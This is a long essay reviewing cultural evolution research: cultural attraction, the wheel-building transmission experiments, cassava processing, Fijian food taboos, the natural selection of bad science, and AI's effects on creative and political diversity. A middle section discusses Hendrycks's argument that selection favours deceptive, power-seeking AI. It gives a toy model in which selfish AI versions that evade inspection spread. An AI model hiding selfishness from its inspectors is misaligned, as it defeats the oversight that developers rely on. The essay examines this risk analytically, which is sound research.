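Economic competition doesn't explain where people's preferences come from, and part of the explanation may lie in how human minds handle what they learn. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued since the 1990s that people seldom copy ideas from one another, and instead rebuild them from what they noticed and remembered. Because people's minds and circumstances are similar, they tend to rebuild an idea towards the same forms each time they pass it on, a tendency called cultural attraction. If this tendency is strong, a custom can be common and stable even though nobody copied it accurately or preferred it to an alternative, so there is less for selection to explain.

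Other critics think selection matters less because identifiable people and organisations often shape practices on purpose. AI is an obvious case, since companies decide which systems to build and sell.

### How retelling can stabilize a story

Claidière and Sperber (2024) explain in *Cultural Attractors* that a trait can remain stable in a population even if people change it every time they pass it on, as long as their changes converge. An attractor is a form around which the resulting versions cluster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it need not be attractive in the ordinary sense. An attractor is only a statistical pattern, so researchers still have to find out what causes the clustering.

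The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a folktale, some versions of which are easier to remember than others. With some invented numbers, suppose that a teller who heard the most memorable ending repeats it 80 per cent of the time and otherwise garbles it. A teller who heard a different ending remembers it wrongly and tells the memorable one 40 per cent of the time. If p is the share of tellers who use the memorable ending, then

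Δp = 0.4(1 − p) − 0.2p.

The share of versions with the memorable ending rises from 10 per cent to 44 per cent after one retelling and 58 per cent after two. It eventually settles at two thirds, even though one in five people who hear that ending fail to pass it on.

Under content bias, a teller who had heard two versions would repeat the more memorable one. The change would be B p(1 − p), which is zero if nobody tells the memorable ending, because tellers can choose only between versions they have heard. With attraction, 40 per cent of tellers would still produce that ending in the next round without having heard it. The two effects are easy to confuse because the same quirk of memory can cause both.

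Guided variation can also introduce a variant that nobody taught, but it does so through the learner's own trial or reasoning, whereas a teller who misremembers an ending may not know that she has changed anything. Attraction of this kind fits awkwardly into Boyd and Richerson's division of forces, because it is neither chosen nor random. In the Price equation it would count as transmission. It can therefore also move a whole culture in one direction without anyone choosing the result.

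A transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant learns from the output of the one before, can separate attraction from content bias. If each person hears only one version, they can't choose between versions, so any consistent change must come from reconstruction. Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier used such chains in 2015 to study bloodletting, which many unrelated societies have practised for different illnesses. In their American experiments, stories about bloodletting survived retelling longer than stories about some other treatments. This result could support either theory, since people might prefer to copy memorable stories. Better evidence for attraction is that a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting as people retold it. But the participants may have known about bloodletting from history lessons, so the experiment doesn't show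 that the attractor is innate. Chains of language models also have attractors.

### Whether attraction can explain local tools

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply that innate attractors can hardly explain tools that are finely adapted to one place, such as the kayak. People everywhere are born with much the same psychology, but few could build a seaworthy kayak after glimpsing one. The kayak's design is easier to explain if generations of learners kept earlier builders' improvements and preferred to copy the boats that worked.

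Attraction theorists can answer that the factors that draw people towards a form need not be innate, or even mental. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes dry stone walling, in which each stone presents a new problem, so a waller cannot learn the skill by imitation and instruction alone. Gravity and the shapes of the stones lead wallers around the world towards similar solutions, while differences between granite and limestone help explain local styles. Local conditions may also partly determine whether a language has a separate word for blue or one word for both blue and green. These conditions include how much ultraviolet light there is and whether people live near a large body of water.

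This is a good answer for walls, because a badly placed stone wobbles immediately and the waller can move it. It is less convincing for boats, whose faults may appear only in a storm. The builder may drown before he can correct the design, which makes selection among builders the more plausible explanation. The answer also makes attraction theory harder to refute. If anything that makes people's versions alike counts as a cause of attraction, the theory explains little until someone names the cause and shows where it operates. The theory's supporters have begun to do this for particular times and places.

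Later models combine attraction with selection. Henrich and Boyd (2002) modelled people whose minds pull every idea strongly towards one of several forms. Nearly everyone then ends up with one of those forms, and even weak selection can decide which becomes common. In *Culture without copying or selection* (2021), Alberto Acerbi and colleagues used simulations to show that attraction alone can keep a culture stable, and that accurate copying can add to the stability. Alex Mesoudi argued in the same year that both processes operate, and that their relative importance varies between parts of culture.

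They can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose that novices tend to make arrows 60 centimetres long because that feels right in the hand, but that arrows of 100 centimetres kill the most game. In each generation, reconstruction closes a fraction m of the gap to 60, and selection closes a fraction k of the gap to 100. The average length settles at

x = (60m + 100k)/(m + k).

Arrows end up 70 centimetres long when m = 0.3 and k = 0.1, and 90 centimetres long when the two values are swapped. Either length could persist for centuries, so an archaeologist can't tell from stability alone which process was stronger. Watching novices who have only one arrow to copy would help. Attraction is at work if their arrows consistently come out shorter than the one they copied, and selection is at work if they copy accurately but prefer to learn from the hunters with the best arrows.

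For value drift, strong attraction would mean that values far from what people readily reconstruct need constant teaching to survive. Hanson already describes something like this in his account of a return to what people find natural.

### Whether culture has units that one can count

If people rebuild ideas instead of copying them, it is unclear what p counts in these equations. The anthropologist Adam Kuper objects that an idea about God cannot be separated from the other ideas in the same religion. The philosopher William Wimsatt adds that an idea has no fixed number of parents, so culture has no equivalent of Mendel's laws of inheritance.

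The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several answers to this objection. What a gene does also depends on other genes and on the environment, yet biologists still study genes. Most researchers outside memetics need only measure how common a belief or practice is at two different times. That is easy for family size but hard for faith in God, so the objection does limit where the models are useful. Henrich and Boyd's 2002 result also helps answer the objection, because strong attraction would sort a continuous range of ideas into a few distinct ones.

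Some researchers have built the connections between ideas into their models. In a 2009 model, people are either open to new traits or conservative. An open person can learn to be conservative, but a conservative person has stopped learning, so she can't become open. Conservatism can therefore spread even if nobody prefers it, because the traits a person already has determine which others she can acquire.

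Vague terms are a more practical problem. *Cultural evolution: A review of theoretical challenges* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model in which Henrich found that social learning produces S-shaped adoption curves and "environmental learning" does not. The philosopher Tim Lewens noticed that Henrich's definition of environmental learning includes learning from one's social environment. The two categories overlap, so an S-shaped curve like the one for hybrid corn can't show which kind of learning produced it.

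The philosopher Elliott Sober worries that the models leave out what social scientists most want to know. For example, they want to know why Italian women decided to have two children, and not just what followed from that decision. Richerson and Boyd answer that people are poor at intuiting the combined effect of many individual decisions. The conformity model supports them, since few would guess that a population can lose a practice that everyone slightly prefers. But Sober is right that the model doesn't explain why people prefer the practice.

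### Hendrycks's argument that selection will favour selfish AI

Design is a harder test for selection, because designers can foresee some of the results. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that design will not protect people from selection. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, describes his argument as starting from the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the three conditions for evolution. According to the argument, AI systems will evolve by natural selection because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.

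Hendrycks also argues that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, because those that protect themselves and gather resources leave more descendants. Animals can evolve to help relatives, or others who may return the favour, but he doubts that kinship or reciprocity would lead far more capable AI systems to help people. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and to seek power. AI systems can also be copied and changed much faster than animals reproduce, which would leave people little time to respond.

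### AI development as the breeding of domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary, their temperament is partly heritable, and some have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The three conditions can be met whether selection is blind or done by people, but Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness depends on selection being blind.

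Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems were thoroughly domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided which ones to train, release and discard. This did not make them safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred fighting dogs. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, they would be feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

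Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must make technology less safe. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted to survive and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. However, passengers are on board when a plane crashes, while the customers who buy an AI system may not be the people it harms, in which case their preferences would do less to make it safe. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has more uses and even its developers don't understand how it works, but they see no reason why this difficulty should favour selfishness in particular.

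### Traits that breeders did not seek

Breeders, however, often get traits they did not want. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potatoes that became poisonous. The Lenape potato, for example, went on sale in the United States in the 1960s. Its breeders had selected it for making good crisps but had not been measuring a natural toxin in it, and they withdrew it when the level turned out to be too high.

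Laying hens are a closer parallel to Hendrycks's worry. If breeders choose hens by how many eggs each one lays, they may favour birds that do well by bullying their neighbours. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment in which he housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected the family as a whole. Between the second and fourth generations, annual deaths in the shared cages fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the hens laid more eggs. So deliberate breeding can reward harmful behaviour, but breeders who notice the problem can change what they select for. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update that flattered users.

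The danger is greater if the selectors can't see the trait. Suppose that a few versions of an AI system happen to be selfish, and that those which pass inspection are 20 per cent more likely than other versions to be kept and copied, because they also score well on tests. If inspectors catch and discard a fraction d of the selfish versions, selfishness spreads when

1.2(1 − d) > 1,

which means when they catch fewer than about 17 per cent. If 10 per cent of versions are selfish, the share rises to 11.8 per cent after a round in which inspectors catch none, and falls to 8.5 per cent if they catch 30 per cent. Moderately good inspection would be enough here, but only if it stays good. The selfish versions that survive are the ones that were hardest to catch, so d could fall over time.

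Boudry and Friederich suspect that arguments about deception are circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. The objection is fair if deception is meant to explain where selfishness comes from. Here, deception explains only why selfishness spreads after appearing by accident, and selection always starts from variation that something else produced. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

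The domestication reply therefore shows that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions, but the conclusion could still be true. Evidence from successive AI systems could help settle whether it is. Deliberate design is the better explanation if traits that developers try to remove become rarer, even on independent tests not used in training, whereas Hendrycks's account gains support if those traits become more common because they help systems pass tests or win customers.

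### Who gets to design a practice

Some people have much more influence than others over which practices everyone follows, much as breeders have more control than dogs over how dogs are bred. The historian Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin objected in 1999 that evolutionary accounts of culture leave out power and the particular history of each society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have answered by distinguishing strict analogies with natural selection from looser approaches that only track how common a practice is. That distinction addresses the objection that culture has no equivalent of biological reproduction, but it doesn't add power to the models.

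In *Beyond social learning* (2021), the cultural evolutionists Singh, Acerbi and colleagues name power and competition as the two most important influences on culture that their field has underexplored. People compete to set rules that serve themselves, and the rules often reflect who is best able to enforce them. Singh and colleagues use this idea to explain food taboos in small societies, rules about how children must treat their fathers, and the political institutions of colonial powers.

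In the earlier model of punishment, breaking a norm saved a person 5, so at least six neighbours had to be ready to fine him 1 each. A chief who can fine people 6 can uphold a norm alone, so he can also choose which one. His preferences then explain more about the group's norm than its history of learning does.

A norm that many people enforce will survive almost anyone's departure, but one that only a chief enforces should weaken when he dies or loses his guards, and change when his interests do. A norm that outlasts him could still have begun as his design, because people who grew up obeying it may have learned to punish one another for breaking it.

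## Whether useful or harmful practices can spread without being understood

People may keep following a norm after the chief who designed it is gone and everyone has forgotten its purpose. If the norm still helps people who can't explain it, copying and selection are producing a benefit that people usually credit to understanding and planning. Boyd and Henrich think much traditional technology developed this way. Harmful practices could spread the same way if people copy them for reasons other than usefulness.

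People can intend a practice's result without understanding how the practice works. A cook who knows no chemistry can still intend to bake bread. So evidence that people lacked understanding doesn't by itself show that a result was independent of their intentions.

### Faster wheels without better explanations

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions. A wheel is easier to spin when the weights are close to the axle, and a lopsided wheel starts faster if its centre of mass is in the right place. Few people know about these two effects, and a good wheel has to balance them.

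The students worked in 14 transmission chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student. Each then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which closed about 70 per cent of the gap to the maximum of 154. The average score on these predictions barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 10.

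In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for their successor. This made no noticeable difference to speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, six received one that covered both effects, 32 received one that covered a single effect, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students whose inherited theory covered a single effect did better on questions about that effect and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they tried mainly the kinds of wheel recommended in the theory.

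The finding about understanding is less secure than the one about speed. The statistical estimate is consistent with a gain of up to a quarter of a point per generation, or one point over a whole chain. The test also offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, 2021) repeated the experiment in Lyon with longer tests that left this answer out. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a post by one of the team, understanding then rose along with speed. But the extra answer can't fully explain the different results. Even if it lowered every student's score by a third, a rise from 6 to 9 would still appear as a rise from 4 to 6.

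A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Wheels again became faster, but people with higher test scores did not build faster ones. The theories that participants wrote improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. Their complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Participants read their predecessor's theory before they started, so good theories could have accumulated through copying, just as good wheels did.

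Heyes thinks part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the term "causal understanding". Osiurak and colleagues sometimes use it to mean reasoning about causes in general, and sometimes a practical feel for physics that people can't put into words. The French students seem to have had some of this feel. They rarely put the centre of mass where it would slow the wheel down, and Derex and colleagues accept that this sped up the improvement. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) goes further and argues that such reasoning lets learners converge on good designs by reconstructing them, which is close to Sperber's idea of cultural attraction.

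The experiments show that people can come close to the best design without being able to explain it. But every student was trying to build a faster wheel and saw the speed after each attempt, so the experiments don't show that this can happen without anyone aiming at the result.

### Cassava and benefits that nobody can see

Some traditional ways of preparing food are harder to explain, because their benefits take years to appear. Henrich's best-known example is cassava, a root crop. Some varieties contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, and Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of their day removing it. The steps up to and including boiling remove most of the cyanide and the bitter taste. The women then leave the cassava to rest for a few days, which removes nearly all the remaining cyanide.

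In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argued that Tukanoans could hardly have learned from experience that cassava should be left to rest during processing. Skipping this step would leave cyanide that causes goitre or nerve damage only after a long time, and because the process works, they would rarely have seen a case. In his view, they keep the step because natural selection favoured people who trust tradition over their own judgement.

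Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler reason for the resting step. They asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relied on, whether resting changes the bread. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. Resting also takes time but little work, whereas the laborious steps have obvious benefits. Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it, and suggest giving people from other cultures both kinds of bread to see which they prefer.

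A reader of their essay pointed to a case that the physician Hans Rosling investigated in Mozambique in 1981. After a bad harvest, farmers sold their processed cassava at high prices, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the field. An epidemic of paralysis followed. Everyone there had known that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone becoming ill from cassava. This supports part of Henrich's argument, because people had kept taking a precaution without knowing what it prevented. Mercier answered that the symptoms seemed to be acute, so the case provides little evidence about the slow damage that the last Tukanoan step prevents.

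If Tukanoans rest their cassava for the taste, the health benefit is still unintended, but it is also easier to lose. A cook who found a quicter way to make the bread sour could skip the resting step and leave cyanide in the bread without noticing. Conformist cooks would be slower to take the shortcut. Either way, *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who don't know why a technique works may not be able to adapt it when conditions change.

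Henrich's more general argument is that nobody can have reasoned out such techniques alone. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) puts it, if one clever hunter-gatherer could have worked out how to make the local arrows, clever European explorers should have managed it too. The reviewer adds that Henrich does little to demystify "cultural evolution" as the alternative. But the explorers' failure shows only that one person could not work out the whole technique quickly, and many people could still have reasoned out one step each.

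### Fijian food taboos

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. Large reef fish can carry ciguatera, a toxin that can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, found that 58 per cent of adults in three villages had had fish poisoning at least once. When they asked mothers about 17 foods, more than 87 per cent said that moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle were taboo in pregnancy. All five can be toxic, and no harmless food came close to that level.

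Henrich and Henrich also took detailed histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies. The women's risk of fish poisoning was 7 per cent a year in ordinary adult life. It was 4.8 per cent in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, when nausea no longer put them off fish, and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding. These reductions of about 30 and 60 per cent rest on memory and on few cases. The breastfeeding rate means roughly 10 poisonings among the 75 women, compared with 25 at their ordinary rate. Almost everyone kept the main taboos, so Henrich and Henrich could not compare women who kept them with women who didn't. They acknowledge that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding may have lowered the risk.

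Most women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders, and almost a quarter mentioned "wise women" with a reputation for knowing about medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. Henrich and Henrich argue that learning from the family and then from respected women can preserve a useful set of taboos. The women's answers are good evidence of how they learn the taboos today, but they don't show how the taboos began. The villagers know that fish can poison people, so someone may once have reasoned that pregnant women should avoid the most dangerous ones.

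Wide agreement doesn't prove that a taboo works, either. *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to the study, reports that villagers expected the community to be angry with a woman who broke a taboo, which could keep even a useless one in place. Some women also avoided harmless foods, such as freshwater eels. Henrich and Henrich suspect that women who were unsure about these eels extended the moray taboo to them, because villagers consider the two animals similar. Women who avoided freshwater eels also agreed less with the majority about the other foods (87 per cent against 93), as one would expect if they had been taught less clearly. These women seem to have produced a taboo with no benefit by reconstructing a rule they had not fully learned.

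### How honest laboratories could come to publish more errors

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that careless research methods can spread even if every scientist is honest. Scientists need publications to get jobs, and journals prefer positive results. Methods that produce many positive results, true or false, therefore help the scientists who use them to succeed and to train students in the same methods.

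Their simulation contains 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes over its methods. More careful work takes longer, so in each round a laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory detects a true one with probability W, its power, which is 0.8 at the start. It mistakes a false one for true with probability

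α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

All positive results on new hypotheses are published, but no negative ones. If statistical power stays at 0.8 and nobody replicates anyone else's studies, these assumptions give the following results over 100 rounds, the expected lifetime of a laboratory.

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | Papers | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
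| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, eight against five, but these are mixed in with 60 false ones.

After every round, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest, then draws ten again and lets the most successful one found a successor. The successor inherits its parent's methods, but one time in a hundred its effort differs slightly. All laboratories start with an effort of 75. Over a million rounds, effort falls and false findings increase, although no laboratory ever changes its methods to get ahead.

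A million rounds is 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, far longer than modern science has existed. The simulation is therefore evidence about the direction of change, not its speed. Smaldino and McElreath note that change would be faster if scientists also copied successful colleagues.

### Why repeating studies did not help

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having laboratories check one another's results did not stop effort from collapsing, even when half of all studies were replications. Journals in the model published every replication, and a replication earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it.

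With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but only the most successful laboratories produced new ones. Suppose that ten careless laboratories each have a 30 per cent chance of never getting caught. The chance that at least one escapes is 97 per cent, and that one will have more papers than any careful rival. Harsh punishment does little to stop careless methods from spreading if only the most successful laboratory passes on its methods and that laboratory was never caught.

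Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found an error in the original code. Laboratories were supposed to evolve their own rate of replication, but the code kept using the initial rate of 1 per cent. In the corrected version, replication rises to almost 100 per cent of studies after about 730,000 rounds and then declines. It rises because, at an effort of 75, a study of a new hypothesis has only a 12.5 per cent chance of producing a paper, while a replication is certain to earn half the credit of one. If one ignores later bonuses and penalties, new hypotheses earn more credit on average only once effort has fallen below about 4. The main conclusion still held, because by then laboratories were doing their replications carelessly too.

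### The survey of statistical power

To see whether real science behaves like this, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. For small effects it averaged 24 per cent and showed no upward trend, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned of the problem in 1962 and many others had repeated his warning.

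This shows that a bad practice can persist for decades after experts have explained what is wrong with it. It is weaker evidence for the model, because the model predicts that methods get worse and the survey found that they stayed equally bad. Statistical power is also not the same as effort or as W, which covers the whole process of reaching a conclusion.

Researchers might also run studies with low statistical power deliberately, to advance their careers. Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, cites a model in which researchers maximize their success by running small studies with only 10 to 40 per cent power. Smaldino and McElreath accept that real scientists are probably a mixture of people who act strategically and people who follow bad habits in good faith, and that we can't tell from the evidence how many there are of each.

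### Reforms that change the result

Publishing negative results would remove much, but not all, of the advantage of carelessness. If every study in the simulation led to a paper, the laboratory with an effort of 1 would still publish 1.6 times as many papers as the one with an effort of 75, because it works faster. Rewarding care directly looks more promising. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) found that false discoveries became rarer if funders chose winners at random from the proposals that met a standard of rigour. Better peer review and the publication of negative results strengthened the effect.

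In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let laboratories spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses more likely to be true. In their model, this restored careful work even without replication. The result must depend on how much effort and theory slow a laboratory down, because better hypotheses alone would not be enough in the original simulation. Even if nine in ten hypotheses were true, the least careful laboratory there would still publish about 1.7 times as much as the careful one. The claim that pressure to publish inevitably ruins research is therefore too strong, but nobody has yet tested on real laboratories which model is closer to the truth.

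### How much of this is blind selection

None of these cases clearly shows a practice spreading by blind selection. In the wheel experiment, the students got the result they were aiming for, so it isn't independent of their intentions in any of the three senses. Cassava is a better example of people choosing for reasons unrelated to the overall result, whether they rest it because they like the taste or because everyone else rests it. For this to be blind selection, families who skipped the last step must have had fewer surviving children or less influence as teachers, and the evidence doesn't show whether they did.

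Natural selection alone would probably have been too slow to spread the Fijian taboos, though it could have contributed. If the taboos account for the whole difference in poisoning, they spare 7 or 8 in every 100 children an exposure to the toxin. If, for illustration, one exposure in ten would have killed the child, families with the taboos would raise about 0.8 per cent more children, and the taboos would take around 600 generations, or 15,000 years, to spread from 1 per cent of families to half. People have lived in Fiji for about 3,000 years, and selection alone could have spread the taboos that far in that time only if about half of all exposures were fatal. It is more likely that people noticed which fish made them ill, or learned from respected women who had.

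The simulated laboratories come closest to blind selection, since nobody in the simulation makes a choice. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the lengthening of giraffes' necks. But a real hiring committee that counts papers is making a deliberate choice, even if it wants good scientists and does not foresee that the choice will lower the quality of research.

The scientists' case fits the third sense, in which someone intends a good result but the practice lasts for another reason. A researcher may use her supervisor's methods because she wants to find the truth, but that doesn't explain why the supervisor had a laboratory to teach her in while a more careful colleague had left the profession.

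The committees could change how they judge candidates, but they would have to do it together. Smaldino and McElreath point out that such changes often put whoever goes first at a disadvantage. A student from the first department to stop counting papers would still have to apply for jobs at departments that count them.

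## How AI changes the variety of practices

Selection can only work on differences that already exist. In the simulated laboratories, those differences came from small random changes in effort. In real cultures, they come from people making mistakes, experimenting or combining things they learned from different teachers. AI systems now introduce differences too, and they could increase or reduce the number of practices a society has to choose from.

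In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue that AI changes variation, transmission and selection at once. They compare this with Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder arrived from China (variation), Gutenberg began to print (transmission) and scholars began to admire the classical world again (selection). Today, game-playing programs and image generators produce new variants, chatbots pass on what people have written, and recommender systems influence what people see. The framework classifies these effects but doesn't predict their direction. For example, they allow that AI could either help more people create things or crowd them out.

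Brinkmann and colleagues also distinguish programs that learn by trial and error, which can find things no person has tried, from language models, which mainly learn to reproduce human writing. The distinction is less clear than it was in 2023, because companies now train language models partly by trial and error. But it helps explain why some evidence suggests that AI increases variety and other evidence suggests that AI reduces it.

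### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher on novelty and 9.0 per cent higher on usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) than those who worked alone. The least creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

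Access to AI also brought each story closer to the average story in its group. The shift was less than one point on a 100-point similarity scale, but the stories people wrote alone spanned only about eight points, so the shift was roughly a tenth of their range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while readers get a narrower range of stories.

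The narrowing of variety is larger when AI does all the work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a comparison of ideas for new toys in which every human idea was unlike all the others, but only 6 per cent of ChatGPT's were.

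What this does to a whole population depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure variety as the average difference between two works drawn at random. Let x be the share of people who use AI. Two works made without AI differ by H on average, two works made with it differ by A, and one of each differ by M. The variety of the whole collection is then

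D = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M.

Suppose, for illustration, that the average difference between two people's work is H = 0.6 when neither uses AI, A = 0.3 when both do, and M = 0.7 when only one does. Variety, measured as the average difference across all pairs, rises slightly from 0.60 to 0.62 as the first fifth of the population takes up AI, because AI users' work differs so much from non-users' work. It falls to about 0.58 when half the population uses AI and to 0.30 when everybody does. A society could therefore look more varied during the early years of a technology that later makes it more uniform.

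Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of eight creative tasks under 11 arrangements. One task was to explain why the stars are disappearing from the sky one by one. People suggested that aliens were draining the stars, or that the world was an illusion whose artist had begun to erase it. The AI's answers included three versions of a sheet or wave of dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Variety fell most when people copied the output of a single model. It was usually higher when the answers came from five models playing many characters, and in several of these cases it was highest when only some people used AI.

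Studies disagree about which part of the work people should do themselves. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a synthesis in which AI makes work more uniform if it supplies the ideas, but largely doesn't if it refines people's ideas. Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the reverse. When AI suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, explanations were more varied than those people wrote alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and AI did the writing. Part of the conflict may come from the measure, which compares whole texts and so presumably picks up shared style as well as shared ideas. The type of suggestion may also matter, since a three-sentence plot leaves a writer less to invent than a loose hint.

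Incentives also affect variety, though the effect appears small. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), rewarding originality made AI-assisted stories modestly more varied, even among stories of the same technical quality.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated a population taking up AI by mixing works from people they had assigned to different arrangements. None of these people learned from the others' work, so the results describe a single round of output. The effect could grow or shrink once people start learning from what AI helped to write.

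### Political opinions

Short stories are quite different from norms, but similar results exist for political writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on issues such as immigration and healthcare. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the writer's notes, full text or rating of the issue to produce another paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers changed only 23 per cent of these paragraphs and preferred them to their own 63 per cent of the time.

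About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike on 22 of 29 attributes. For example, the standard deviation of the writers' apparent confidence fell from 24.1 points to 20.5, a loss of about 28 per cent of the variance. This was partly because AI raised apparent confidence most for writers who had sounded unsure of themselves. In a follow-up study, warning writers about such distortions did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often.

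But the same paragraphs made writers' political positions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. People on opposite sides could come to sound more alike while appearing to disagree more. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports instead that heavy use of AI moved essays from arguing for or against something towards neutrality. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the AI some indication of the writer's opinion, while someone who leaves a whole essay to AI may never have told it which side to take.

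These are changes in what people publish. Even if the writers' own views stay the same, readers have only the text to learn from.

### When people keep what machines discover

The best-known case of AI adding to human culture comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that, by its own calculation, only one human player in 10,000 would make. AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, and its successor learned without any human games. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the quality of professional players' decisions had hardly changed since 1950 but rose suddenly after the match. Players copied the program and also began to make moves that neither AlphaGo nor earlier players had made.

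A strong program can also reduce variety. Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. *AI and jobs* summarizes their finding that individual players improved but converged on similar opening moves. A program can introduce a better variant and still leave fewer variants in use, because people switch to the better one.

Two experiments have tested whether people keep a machine's discovery after the machine is gone. In the first (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*), 177 people looked for profitable routes through small networks in which each move won or lost points. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even if a larger gain follows. The researchers set up 1,600 transmission chains of eight players, each of whom watched the previous player's route before choosing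 their own. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm that readily accepted early losses.

On networks where people's caution was a handicap, the player immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players in all-human chains. The next player's advantage was about 13 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and later players had none. People copied about 17 per cent fewer of the algorithm's moves than they would have copied from an equally successful person. They did not know it was an algorithm, so distrust of machines cannot explain this. They were also less likely to copy other people's routes when these included large losses. The chains drifted back to what people find natural, as Sperber's theory of cultural attraction would predict.

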